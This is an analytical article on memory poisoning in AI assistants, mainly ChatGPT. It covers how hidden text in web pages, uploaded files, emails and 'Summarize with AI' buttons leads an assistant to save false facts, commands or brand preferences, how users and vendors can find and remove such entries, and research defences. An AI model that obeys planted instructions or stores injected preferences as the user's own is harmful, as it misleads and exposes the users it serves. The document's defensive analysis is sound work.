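No published study seems to have tested whether people can find planted entries in their own memory lists. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) collected some relevant background for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They had ChatGPT users open their lists and asked how many memories they contained, whether the users had known about the feature and whether they planned to remove anything, but the paper does not report the answers.

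Columbia Journalism Review counted five uses of "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation about memory. Users have that control only if they find the settings, and a small experiment suggests many would not. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a chat app with 12 saved memories. Each participant sent the assistant sensitive information from a made-up scenario, and was then told to assume they did not want the assistant to remember it.

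Only three participants found the memory list by themselves. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation, which in ChatGPT would have left the memory in place. The researchers used their own app, so people might do better or worse with ChatGPT or Gemini. But the task was easier than finding a planted memory, because the participants knew what they wanted to remove.

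Some participants also doubted that forgetting had worked. One asked the assistant to forget a phone number, and after it confirmed, asked for the number again. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible higher up in the chat, and the participant did not believe the assistant. A user who has just deleted a planted entry can test the deletion better in a new chat, but the list of saved memories is still stronger evidence than the assistant's answer.

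In a separate survey by Xu and colleagues, some users complained that long memory lists were hard to search. One of the 18 people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The "Memory updated" notice may not send users there either, since Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that it did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something. Since then, ChatGPT has also begun to remember things that users cannot see in full, as reported in the Tom's Guide headline *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

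A user who never opens the list might still notice that the answers have become biased, but this is difficult because there is no normal answer to compare them with. Wang and colleagues asked models to suggest companies that the user might like. When the models had no information about a user, they named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. When real users asked the same question in their own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. So an assistant recommending Brand X to one person but not to a friend is weak evidence of planting.

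Asking the same question in a temporary chat is a better test. But even if Brand X disappears from the answer, a genuine entry, such as one about the user's budget, could be why it appeared before, so the user still has to read the list.

### An absurd age, a command and a brand

If the user does open the list and read every entry, their chance of catching a planted one probably depends on its content. No study has tested this, so the comparison below is inferred from the cases and from what ordinary lists contain.

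The entry in Rehberger's demonstrations that gave the user's age as 102 would be the easiest to catch, mainly because people know their own age. A 40-year-old would also notice an entry that gave their age as 43, or one with the wrong name, city or number of children. Rehberger had good reason to choose obvious falsehoods, since they made it clear that the attack had worked. But his examples may make readers too confident that they would recognise a planted memory.

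A planted command to open a web page at the start of every conversation stands out, but genuine memory lists also include many style instructions, such as a request for concise replies. An attacker can word a command as a user's preference, as Rehberger did with the false maintenance notice. A user skimming the list might accept a stated preference for checking all medical answers against a particular website, because it sounds like a sensible precaution.

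The entries that the 31 companies Microsoft identified wanted to plant would mostly be of this kind, because they are instructions about which source to trust. Some would be easy to notice, since few people describe a company as the universal platform for event planning. Others would be harder to spot, because a regular reader of a financial blog might well have told ChatGPT to rely on it.

The preference for Brand X is the hardest of the three to spot. People know their age, but they may not know whether they prefer one brand of headphones, or remember whether they ever told ChatGPT that they do. If they have ever asked about headphones, they may assume that ChatGPT inferred the preference from that, as it did for the user who asked for bands like Nirvana.

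Looking for an entry that seems doubtful is also an unreliable way to find a planted memory, because genuine entries can be doubtful too. At the rate measured using GPT-4o in the donated histories, about three entries in a list of 32 would lack good support. A user looking for the one entry that seemed wrong might delete one of those, stop there and leave the Brand X entry in place.

The entry "the user prefers Brand X" may even become true, if the user follows the assistant's advice, buys Brand X headphones and likes them. Someone reviewing it six months later would find nothing wrong, although a stranger wrote it and it led to the purchase.

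Showing where a memory came from would help most with this third type. The interview study proposes that every memory should show its origin, and that users should be able to approve, edit or reject new memories before the assistant stores them. If the Brand X entry listed the page of headphone reviews as its source, the user would see at once where it came from. For a summary button, the label would have to show the message itself. A label that attributed the memory only to the user's own request would make a planted entry look more trustworthy than the genuine ones around it.

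Promotional entries nearly always have to name what they promote, so users without such a record can go through the list looking only for companies, products and websites, and delete any entries they would not miss. They don't need to work out who wrote each entry. A mistaken deletion is easy to fix, because a user who does prefer Brand X can tell the assistant again.

The shortcut does not work for altered medical details like those in Radware's test. Deleting every entry about health could also remove the record of a real allergy, so the user has to compare each detail with a prescription or a doctor's letter.

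## Mid-2026: ChatGPT's memory becomes a summary, and deletion takes more steps

Until April 2025, ChatGPT kept its memories in one list, so a user who read the whole list would see any planted entry. OpenAI then let ChatGPT draw on past chats too, and in June 2026 the company began replacing the list with a summary that ChatGPT continually rewrites. A false detail can now be in several places, and deleting it from one doesn't remove it from the others.

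### A profile that users could not open

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would refer to all of a user's past conversations as well as saved memories. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. In June, free users got a lighter version that drew on recent conversations. Users in most of Europe had to turn the feature on themselves.

Search Engine Journal reported that users could not view or edit what ChatGPT gathered this way and could only switch the feature on or off. Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the material anyway, and Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes what he found in May 2025.

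A profile in several parts followed the saved memories. On Rehberger's main account it had 15 notes on how he liked ChatGPT to respond, 8 on topics from past conversations and 14 facts about him, such as his name and city. It also had details of his device and habits. Another part covered about 40 recent chats. It included every message he had typed in them, along with a few words summarising each chat. It left out ChatGPT's replies, and Rehberger suspected that including them would have made prompt injection a significant risk.

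Models sometimes invent text when asked to print their instructions, so Rehberger checked his findings on two accounts. Even so, one printout included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened.

The profile also included notes about Rehberger's own attacks. One was that in early 2024 he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember facts, many of them fictional, to test its recall. Another was that he had tried to store information from web pages. ChatGPT was therefore still using those chats a year later. These notes were accurate, because he had been running tests. If an ordinary user's chat contained a planted preference, the same process might have recorded it as the user's own, but Rehberger did not test this.

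Rehberger also found a very limited way to inject text into the short chat summaries, which he said he would explain in a later post.

Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, gives a harmless example of the hidden profile's effect. He asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. With the old list, he could have found and deleted the note responsible, but now there was no note to find. He could instead turn the feature off or archive any chat he did not want ChatGPT to use.

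### Dreaming

In June 2026 OpenAI explained that the hidden profile had come from the first version of dreaming, a background process that combines information from many conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. For its first year, dreaming supplemented these saved memories because it was not good enough to work alone.

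The new version, Dreaming V3, produces the memory summary, a page describing the user's work, interests and plans. OpenAI released it on 4 June to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other plans and countries to follow. Users can go back to the old list in settings, where that option is available.

Dreaming also revises stored memories. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed to say that the user went there in July 2026. This is useful for travel plans, but rewording can make a planted memory harder to recognise, as it can in Gemini's summary. Dreaming may also merge the false detail with true ones.

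The change also affects defences that act when a memory is saved. In the attacks on the old list, ChatGPT called its memory tool during the chat, and Rehberger wanted OpenAI to block that call or ask the user first. Dreaming reads the chat later, so blocking the tool would not by itself keep false information from that chat out of the summary. OpenAI may filter what dreaming reads, but its announcement mentions neither a filter nor a notice, like the old "Memory updated", when the summary changes in the background.

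Constant revision could also help the user. The old list kept a false preference for Brand X headphones until somebody deleted it. Dreaming is supposed to reduce stale and contradictory memories, so it might drop a preference that nothing else in the user's chats supports. I would not count on this, because if the user had praised a different brand a year earlier, dreaming might keep Brand X as the more recent choice.

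OpenAI lists saved memories among the sources ChatGPT may use, so a memory planted in 2024, before the change, could also end up in a 2026 summary.

### What OpenAI's evaluations measured

OpenAI compared three systems: the saved list of 2024, the list combined with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and Dreaming V3. It tested each of them on three abilities:

- recalling facts from earlier chats, such as which camera the user owns
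- following preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian
- staying current when the passage of time changes the right answer

AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports recall scores of 41.5%, 67.9% and 82.8%. On questions that depend on time, ChatGPT's score rose from 9.4% with the original list to 75.1% with Dreaming V3.

The published evaluations measure how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers, assuming that the information came from the user. None of them tests whether it resists planted content. If a web page planted the claim that the user is vegetarian, a model that suggested only vegetarian meals would score well on the preference test. Better recall could make a planted memory more effective once dreaming has saved it.

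OpenAI may have run unpublished security tests. Outside researchers have tested planted memories, but not on Dreaming V3. Pulipaka and colleagues published their attacks against the ChatGPT website in May 2026, before Dreaming V3 came out. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the risk of prompt injection through memory in agents that keep memory files and knowledge bases. Neither result shows how often a false fact would get into ChatGPT's new summary.

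### Five places to delete from

OpenAI's older advice had two steps. To remove something fully, OpenAI told users to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they had first shared the information. By late October 2026, OpenAI was telling them to remove it from everywhere it appears:

- the memory summary
- saved memories
- regular and archived chats
- files in Library, where ChatGPT keeps uploads
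- connected apps

The summary is the least straightforward of these. OpenAI advises users to delete the item there, but the controls it lists include no button for deleting a single item. Users can type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", but this does not delete the information. OpenAI says the option reduces future references to it and leaves the original chat, file or email in place.

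The word "reduces" leaves open the possibility that a planted preference could still affect answers. ChatGPT might stop writing "since you like Brand X" but still put Brand X at the top of its recommendations. OpenAI does not say whether the option prevents that. A user who wants the preference gone should correct the summary and then delete the sources.

Since 12 June 2026, users have also had a "Delete and turn off memory" button. It deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but not past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

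Archived chats are easy to overlook because OpenAI's advice has changed. According to a December 2025 copy of its *Memory FAQ*, archiving a chat was enough to stop ChatGPT from keeping information from it. OpenAI now includes archived chats among the places to clear, so a suspicious chat archived in 2025 still needs to be deleted.

Deleting uploaded files has become a separate step too. ChatGPT began automatically saving them to Library on 23 March 2026 for Plus, Pro and Business users in most countries, and in May for Free and Go users. OpenAI says in its release notes that files stay there until the user deletes them. A document with hidden malicious instructions could therefore remain in Library after the user deletes the chat in which ChatGPT first read it.

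Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading it in future. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting does not remove app data that ChatGPT has already used in a conversation. To remove that data, the user has to delete the conversation. If the false detail came from an email, the email also stays in the user's inbox, and ChatGPT could read it again if the user reconnects the app.

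### What the summary and Sources leave out

A user who corrects the summary and sees Brand X disappear can't be sure that ChatGPT has forgotten it. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the page, or from sources it does not display individually. The effect of "Delete and turn off memory" is also unclear, because OpenAI says the button deletes what the summary shows but does not explain what happens to remembered details the summary leaves out.

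ChatGPT's Sources display, which OpenAI introduced on all consumer plans in May 2026, is more useful for tracing a false memory. An icon below a personalised answer opens a list of the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that contributed to it. Plus and Pro users may also see files and emails. If ChatGPT recommends Brand X, the user can check whether the recommendation came from a saved memory or an old chat, and delete it from there.

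This is the closest ChatGPT has come to showing provenance, but OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. Sources may also lead only to the saved memory, not the document that planted it. It appears only when ChatGPT has used personal context, so a planted preference about headphones might not show up until the user asks about headphones.

Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) claims in its headline that the new system "Limits Audit Trail". That is fair in that the old list gave each memory a separate line, which made it better for checking everything ChatGPT remembers. But the 2024 list didn't show where a memory came from, and Sources sometimes does, so a user investigating a single suspicious answer has better evidence in late 2026 than in 2024.

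Some users want the list back for other reasons. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, says a summary cannot preserve detailed writing standards and procedures that people deliberately saved. Switching back would also let users inspect separate entries. OpenAI does not say whether switching back would undo anything dreaming had already learned.

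### What the 30-day periods cover

OpenAI mentions 30 days in three different connections.

OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. On accounts with the "Reference chat history" setting, turning it off makes OpenAI delete, within 30 days, what ChatGPT had learned from past chats, but not the chats themselves.

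Users cannot undo a deletion during any of these periods. OpenAI's support staff cannot recover a deleted chat, so users who want to keep evidence from it need to copy it before deleting the chat.

OpenAI says only that changes can take time to spread; the periods do not mean that ChatGPT will keep using a deleted memory for a month. Its December 2025 FAQ warned that ChatGPT might refer to deleted information from past chats for a few more days. Google describes a similar delay for Gemini's connected apps.

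### Version history

OpenAI began rolling out version history for saved memories on 15 October 2025, to Plus and Pro users worldwide on the web, according to the release notes. The December 2025 FAQ also lists the controls for managing memory as available only on those two plans. Users could open "view history" from a menu beside the list of memories and restore an earlier version by date. By October 2026, OpenAI said only that version history depended on plan and platform.

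One of Rehberger's 2024 attacks used a web page to make ChatGPT delete every memory in the account. A subscriber can now undo this by restoring the list from the day before. Version history also lets users look up the original wording of an altered entry, such as a changed allergy, without restoring the whole list.

A user who suspects a particular document could look for planted entries by comparing the memory list from before they opened it with the list from afterwards. This only works if ChatGPT kept a version from around that date, and OpenAI does not document how often it saves versions or how long it keeps them.

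Restoring an earlier version can also bring back a planted memory. If a user deleted the Brand X entry in May and restored an April version in June for an unrelated reason, the entry would presumably return.

OpenAI describes version history only for saved memories. It does not list a history among the controls for the memory summary, whereas Google's new summary page for Gemini has one.

### A preference planted in March and found in May

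Suppose a Plus subscriber in the United States uploads a headphone buying guide on 27 March 2026 and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. Hidden text in the guide makes ChatGPT save a false memory that the user prefers Brand X. The account already has 20 genuine saved memories, and ChatGPT adds 12 more genuine ones over the next eight weeks. On 20 May the user asks which headphones to buy, opens Sources below the answer and sees the false memory. The list now has 33 entries, 32 of them genuine.

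The user has four obvious options. No one appears to have tested them on a planted memory, so the results below are inferred from OpenAI's documentation.

| What the user does | Genuine saved memories lost | Where the false preference may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entry | 0 | The March chat, the file in Library, later chats that mention Brand X, details ChatGPT has learned from past chats, older versions of the list |
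| Deletes the entry and the March chat | 0 | The file in Library, later chats, any branch of the March chat, older versions of the list |
| Restores the list from 26 March | 12 | The March chat, the file in Library, later chats, details learned from past chats, versions saved after 27 March |
| Clears all saved memories | 32 | The March chat, the file in Library, later chats, details learned from past chats, possibly older versions of the list |

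Deleting the entry and the chat is the best of the four options for a single false memory. It leaves the genuine entries in place, though the user loses the rest of the March conversation. The user should also delete the guide from Library and, if they ever used ChatGPT's branching feature, which starts a new chat from a point in an old one, check for a second copy of the conversation.

Later chats are harder to deal with. In April, ChatGPT may have mentioned Brand X while helping with a birthday list, and the user may have asked a question about it. The user can search their chats for the brand name, but then has to decide whether to keep each one.

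Restoring an earlier version is more useful when the attacker has planted many entries. If the guide had planted 30 false memories, the user would have to find and delete each one, whereas restoring would remove them all, along with 12 genuine entries. The user could copy those 12 into a document first and ask ChatGPT to save them again. Users who notice the attack sooner also lose fewer genuine entries. On 28 March, restoring the previous day's version would probably have removed none.

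Clearing the list is the worst choice here because it deletes all 32 genuine entries but leaves the chat and the file untouched, so it removes no more of the false preference than deleting one line would. A user who can't tell which entries are false and has no version history may still have to clear the list, and it then makes sense to delete the suspicious chats and files first so that ChatGPT doesn't learn from them again.

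### How a surviving chat could bring the preference back

If the user deletes only the entry, which was enough under the old system, the March chat is still in the account when OpenAI introduces the memory summary in June. Dreaming could then read the chat and add Brand X to the summary.

OpenAI's documentation confirms that ChatGPT can create new memories from remaining chats after a user deletes the old memories and turns memory back on. But no one has publicly shown this happening with a planted memory, so it is unclear how likely that is.

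Whether a planted memory returns depends largely on which parts of a chat dreaming reads. In 2025, Rehberger found that the section on recent chats contained only the user's messages. If dreaming still used only those, it might never read the hidden text in the buying guide, because the user did not type it. A memory planted by a "Summarize with AI" button would be more likely to return, since the request to remember the company appears in the chat as a user message.

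OpenAI has not said whether dreaming now also reads ChatGPT's replies. But it lists Library files as a source for memory, so ChatGPT could still pick up the preference from the guide after the March chat is deleted.

The April conversation may be the biggest problem. If the user asked whether Brand X headphones are comfortable, Dreaming could reasonably treat the question as a sign of interest in the brand, even though the user asked only because ChatGPT had brought it up. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag the question, because the user wrote it.

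After deleting everything, the user can wait a few days and ask about headphones again, preferably in a personalised temporary chat, an option OpenAI added in August 2026. This kind of chat uses existing memories but does not create new ones unless the user saves it. An ordinary chat would leave another conversation about headphones for dreaming to process.

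## Who removes what a patch leaves behind

So far, users have had to remove planted memories themselves. Makers of conventional software have faced this problem before, because an update can fix the flaw that let an intruder in but leave the intruder's tools in place. Official notices describe this happening on Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, Citrix devices in 2023 and Fortinet devices in 2025.

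### Exchange: the FBI deletes web shells

In January and February 2021, hacking groups broke into Exchange servers, which many organisations run for their email, through flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let an outsider control a server remotely. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released updates on 2 March. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021), owners had patched or otherwise protected more than 92% of known Exchange addresses by 25 March. Microsoft warned that patching does not necessarily remove an attacker's access.

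Microsoft also released a tool that scanned servers for known attacks, and owners removed web shells from thousands of computers. The Justice Department (2021) reported that hundreds remained at the end of March. In an affidavit attached to the department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent judged that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the shells themselves. Unique file names and locations made the shells hard to find, and some owners lacked the technical skill to remove them.

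In April the FBI used a warrant to delete the shells that one early group had left. Agents connected to each shell, entered its password, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They had first tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code. Each shell had its own eight-character name, but all sat under the same folder path, which helped to identify them (FBI, 2021).

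The warrant listed the individual shells and did not let agents copy or change anything else. This protected the owners' emails, but it also meant the FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware. The FBI tried to notify every owner by email, directly or through a company likely to have the owner's address.

A server could also look clean and still have an intruder. Microsoft describes a criminal group called Lemon Duck that set up its own access to one server, removed other attackers' tools and closed one of the flaws to keep rivals out.

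### Citrix: administrators end every session

On 10 October 2023, Citrix released an update to fix a flaw in NetScaler, a line of devices that employees use to reach their company's systems from outside. The flaw let attackers take over a session, the connection that stays open after someone logs in, without a password or a second login step. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced the attacks back to late August in *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) and warned that a hijacked session could remain open after the update.

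Mandiant had found no record of the theft on the devices. Shetty (2023), writing for Citrix in *CVE-2023-4966*, told customers that the company could not determine whether a device had been compromised. A month later, *NetScaler investigation recommendations for CVE-2023-4966* (Shetty, 2023) suggested looking for sessions with two mismatched network addresses, but noted that a legitimate user on the move could produce the same pattern.

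Citrix therefore recommended ending all sessions after installing the update. Administrators didn't need to work out which sessions an attacker had stolen, and legitimate users could log in again. Mandiant also advised organisations to consider changing passwords, since an attacker might have used a stolen session to collect some. Customers of Citrix's managed cloud service didn't have to do anything.

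### Fortinet: a later update removes the link

Attackers broke into Fortinet's FortiGate devices through three flaws, possibly as early as 2023. They left a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, in a folder of language files that anyone could open without logging in. The link let them read the device's files, including its full configuration. Fortinet's patches for the flaws did not remove the link, according to *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* (Mankowski, 2025), written for Austria's computer emergency response team.

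Fortinet later released versions of its software that removed what the earlier patches had left behind. *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five of them. CISA adds that Fortinet used telemetry (data it had received about the devices) to identify affected customers and contacted them directly. The Austrian team had been warning network operators since February, two months before Fortinet's public notice.

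Removing the link could not protect data the attackers had already read. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) told organisations to assume that attackers had their passwords and keys, and to reset them all.

| Case | What survived the first update | Who removed it | How they recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Web shells | Owners, then the FBI for one group's remaining shells | Scans for known attacks; for the FBI, a list of shells under a common folder path |
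| Citrix, 2023 | Hijacked sessions | Customers' administrators | They could not do so reliably, so they ended every session |
| Fortinet, 2025 | A link to the device's files | Fortinet's later software, once customers installed it | A signature for the malicious link |

### Where the comparison breaks down

When the FBI deleted a web shell, it could assume the server's owner didn't want it. OpenAI can't assume the same about a planted memory that the user prefers Brand X headphones, because another user may have asked ChatGPT to save exactly that sentence. A signature written to find the planted memory would also match the genuine one.

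The Citrix case is closer because a hijacked session, like a planted memory, looks much like a legitimate one. The equivalent of ending every session would be to clear every ChatGPT user's memory. But logging in again takes a minute, while a user who loses 32 memories may not remember what they were. ChatGPT might also relearn the false preference from an old chat, whereas an ended session does not come back.

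Some planted memories resemble web shells. Rehberger's SpAIware memory contained the address of the server that collected the data, and one of Radware's rules was for ChatGPT to obey emails with a certain subject line. Ordinary users have little reason to save either. An attacker can vary the address, as the Exchange intruders varied their file names, but a vendor could search for the parts of the memory that stay the same.

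OpenAI and Google also have an advantage that Microsoft lacked in 2021. They store memories on their own systems, so they could remove an entry without the user installing anything. The Exchange servers belonged to customers, so Microsoft could only offer updates and tools, and the FBI needed a warrant. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors the internet, was able to identify several thousand compromised Fortinet devices, but no outside group can scan ChatGPT accounts for planted memories.

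The scale of known harm is different too. The FBI's affidavit cites reports of at least 60,000 compromised Exchange customers. For planted memories, there is no figure for affected accounts, only researchers' demonstrations and Microsoft's count of promotional prompts. That makes it harder to justify an intrusive search of everyone's memories than a narrow search for the traces of one known attack.

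### Experiments on entries already stored

Researchers have begun to test whether software can repair a memory store after an attack. They work with experimental agents and memory systems rather than people's ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and they usually know which entries they planted.

With that knowledge, deletion works well. In one test, *MemPoison* removed the planted record from the material the agent had retrieved and reran the question. The measure of poisoned behaviour fell below 3% at every level of attack. *MemPoison* also deleted the record from the store, which is closer to what a user does in settings, and repeated the retrieval. The result supported the same conclusion.

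Removing a planted memory can damage other memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model. After a successful attack, the repair removed the planted memory in 86.3% of cases, but only 62.5% passed the check that the genuine memories were still intact. A vendor that reported only the removal rate would make its cleanup look much better than it was.

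Finding the right entry is the harder part. *MemAudit* (2026) starts after someone has noticed a harmful answer. It estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the answer by considering what would happen without it. It also looks for memories that fit oddly with the rest, and uses both results to rank memories for removal. The method substantially reduced the success of attacks on a question-answering agent and on an agent that carried out longer tasks.

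In the headphone example, such an audit would probably rank the Brand X entry first, because removing it changes the recommendation. But it would also rank that entry first for a user who really prefers Brand X. The audit finds the memory responsible for an answer, but someone still has to decide whether the answer was wrong. The audit also can't start until somebody complains.

A-MemGuard, a defence that later studies often use for comparison, works without a complaint. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes how it works. The agent retrieves several memories and reasons from each one separately. If four past refund cases suggest checking the receipt and a fifth suggests skipping the check, A-MemGuard treats the fifth as suspect. It saves the failures it detects as lessons for later decisions.

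*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits A-MemGuard with stopping more than 95% of attacks while reducing the agent's throughput by about 15%. The survey describes it as requiring agreement before the agent saves new memories, but *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* says it compares memories after retrieval, which would also cover old entries. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well A-MemGuard would clean up an existing store, and it doesn't measure how many genuine memories A-MemGuard would reject.

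*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard, which compares memories with each other, works when an attacker plants few entries but fails when consistent planted entries become the majority. A personal account is more likely to have too few memories to compare, perhaps only one about headphones. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard, had to skip the comparison whenever there was only one record.

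The adapted version quarantined any record whose divergence score exceeded 0.5 and turned it into a negative lesson. If a genuine memory set off a false alarm, the agent would presumably lose that memory and also receive a warning against it.

A simpler approach is to have a second model read the retrieved memories and remove bad ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* compared its own method with this approach, instructing GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove manipulative, toxic or incoherent content, categories that don't include a preference for Brand X.

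*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, includes the most direct comparison of cleanup methods. Its companion benchmark, PurgeBench, plants 30 hostile entries of five kinds, runs a recovery procedure and calculates a score:

RC = HM(ER, UR) × RR

ER is the share of planted content removed, UR is how much useful memory survives, and RR is how well the store resists the planted content coming back. HM is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low, so doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. If ER is 0.9 and UR is 0.6, the harmonic mean is 0.72, and multiplying it by an RR of 0.5 gives a final score of 0.36.

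Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. They were built to find typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts. Using provenance, the record of where each entry came from, worked best, and rolling the store back to an earlier state also helped. The makers of memorywire, whose format records provenance, designed the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

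Other systems leave planted memories in the store and try to weaken them. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) weights memories and suppresses those that look less valuable. In its test, researchers had planted 409 of the 1,118 entries in the store. The agent retrieved few of the planted entries, but attacks still succeeded 41.9% of the time, and the agent completed only 57.5% of its tasks. These results may not carry over to the earlier ChatGPT example, where only one line in 33 was bad, because more than a third of the test store was planted.

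### What a vendor could do about old entries

The strongest argument for having the vendor search accounts and delete planted memories is that it would help people who never open their memory list. But it would also delete many genuine memories. In Bhowmik's experiment, a small model rejected 2.2% of genuine memories. Suppose a filter with that error rate ran over a million accounts with 32 memories each, about the average that Dash, Wu and colleagues found. If one account in a thousand had a planted memory and the filter caught every one, it would delete 1,000 planted memories and about 704,000 genuine ones.

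A search for one attacker's server address would avoid most of those errors. It would also take little work, since the vendor would only need to match text. But it would miss a false fact that the same page had planted, just as the FBI's search for listed shells missed any other malware on the servers.

The effect on users' privacy depends on how the vendor searches their memories. ChatGPT already processes memories to answer questions, so automatically checking them for a hostile address reveals little more. Having employees read every doubtful entry would be much worse, because some memories mention addiction or money troubles. Comparing entries across accounts might reveal a sentence that suddenly appears in thousands of accounts, which no single user could notice, but it would also mean analysing people's memories together.

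Some organisations can already run this kind of search. Microsoft lets them find and remove AI-related data with the tools they use to search email and documents for legal and compliance purposes. This suits an employer investigating a known attack on work accounts. It would be uncomfortable on a personal account, and either way somebody has to know what to search for.

Quarantine means moving a suspect entry out of the model's view, so the user can restore it if the vendor was wrong. It is a better response than deletion to an entry that tells ChatGPT to open a web page in every chat. With medical details, even a temporary mistake could matter. If the vendor hid a true allergy and the user then asked for a recipe, ChatGPT might suggest something dangerous. The vendor would have to tell the user what it had hidden and handle complaints about its mistakes.

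Fortinet shows that a company can notify the customers its records point to even when its detection is imperfect. OpenAI could have done something similar after SpAIware if it kept records of the image addresses its check rejected. A useful message would show the suspect entry and, if possible, the date and the page or file involved. A vague warning to review one's memories would leave the user to look for that entry among the same 33 sentences.

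Notifying users also has drawbacks. Criminals would imitate the notices in phishing emails, so the vendor would do better to show its notices inside the app. Frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore them. The vendor also needs to keep records of suspicious activity long enough to work out whom to warn, which means retaining data about people who did nothing wrong.

A record of each memory's source helps users judge an entry like the Brand X preference and doesn't require the vendor to delete anything. In the PurgeBench test, it was also the most effective means of recovery. But a vendor can't reconstruct a source it never recorded, so this helps less with entries from 2024. Recording sources can also conflict with deletion, because a memory may still name the private chat it came from after the user deletes that chat.

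*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) takes provenance further by signing each memory and recording which earlier memories influenced it. If an untrusted web page leads to one memory, and that memory strongly influences another, the second also counts as untrusted. The system can then refuse to let either justify a sensitive action. In a controlled test of three defences against three kinds of attack, only MemLineage reduced every attack's success rate to zero, and it added less than a millisecond of delay per operation.

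**Limits on what memories can trigger.** MemLineage's final check and OpenAI's 2025 restriction on links can both stop an old entry from causing an action, even if no one has found the entry. Such limits delete nothing and do not require a vendor to read people's memories. However, they can make the assistant less useful to someone who wants a memory to start a task, and they do not stop a planted memory from biasing recommendations.

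OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how researchers at Cisco planted instructions in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through an ordinary software installation. In a related change, Anthropic then stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, where instructions carry the most authority. An old planted memory would have lost that authority once the user updated. The attack had also changed a configuration file for scripts that run automatically, and the post does not report that the update removed the planted instructions or repaired the file.

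### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning among its top ten risks for AI agents. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* illustrates OWASP's guidelines with a personal health app. Several of the guidelines are relevant to cleanup, including recording the source of each memory, watching for suspicious updates and limiting how long an agent keeps data.

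Time limits can remove a planted entry without anyone having to recognise it. Velida considers deleting the app's conversations after 90 days. A similar limit on memories would eventually remove a Brand X preference planted in March, though the user might buy the headphones before then. OWASP recommends setting retention by how sensitive the data is. For memories, this could mean deleting important entries early, since a user's allergy is among the most sensitive entries in the list and among the worst to lose.

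Another guideline is to keep an agent from automatically saving its own output as trusted memory. This would help prevent a deleted preference from returning because ChatGPT repeated it in a later chat.

OWASP also has a tool, Agent Memory Guard, that developers can place between an agent and its memory. *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)* reports that it can quarantine entries and take snapshots, so an operator can return the memory to a known good state. PurgeBench's very low score covered only the tool's content detectors. The snapshots are more promising for recovery, since the same study found rollback effective. Someone still has to know which snapshot came before the attack, and the vendor has to keep old copies of memories the user may since have deleted.

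MITRE, which runs the catalogue of software flaws mentioned earlier, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers planting instructions or preferences in an agent's memory or in a conversation thread. Users have to clean up the memory and the thread separately.

ATLAS recommends memory hardening. As reproduced by PromptRiskDB, this includes outside approval for memory updates, checks on retrieved memories before the agent acts, and "remediation processes for poisoned memory". MITRE's description does not specify who should clean up the memory, so a vendor could follow the advice by building any of the options above or by telling users on a help page to delete the entry.

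### Users can judge, but they cannot easily search

There are good reasons to let users decide which memories to delete. Only the user knows whether they prefer Brand X, and a vendor that quietly deletes memories it finds doubtful will sometimes delete true ones. The memories may also include political or religious views, which a company should be slow to judge. When the FBI removed scripts that no owner wanted, it still worked from a court-approved list and tried to tell the owners afterwards.

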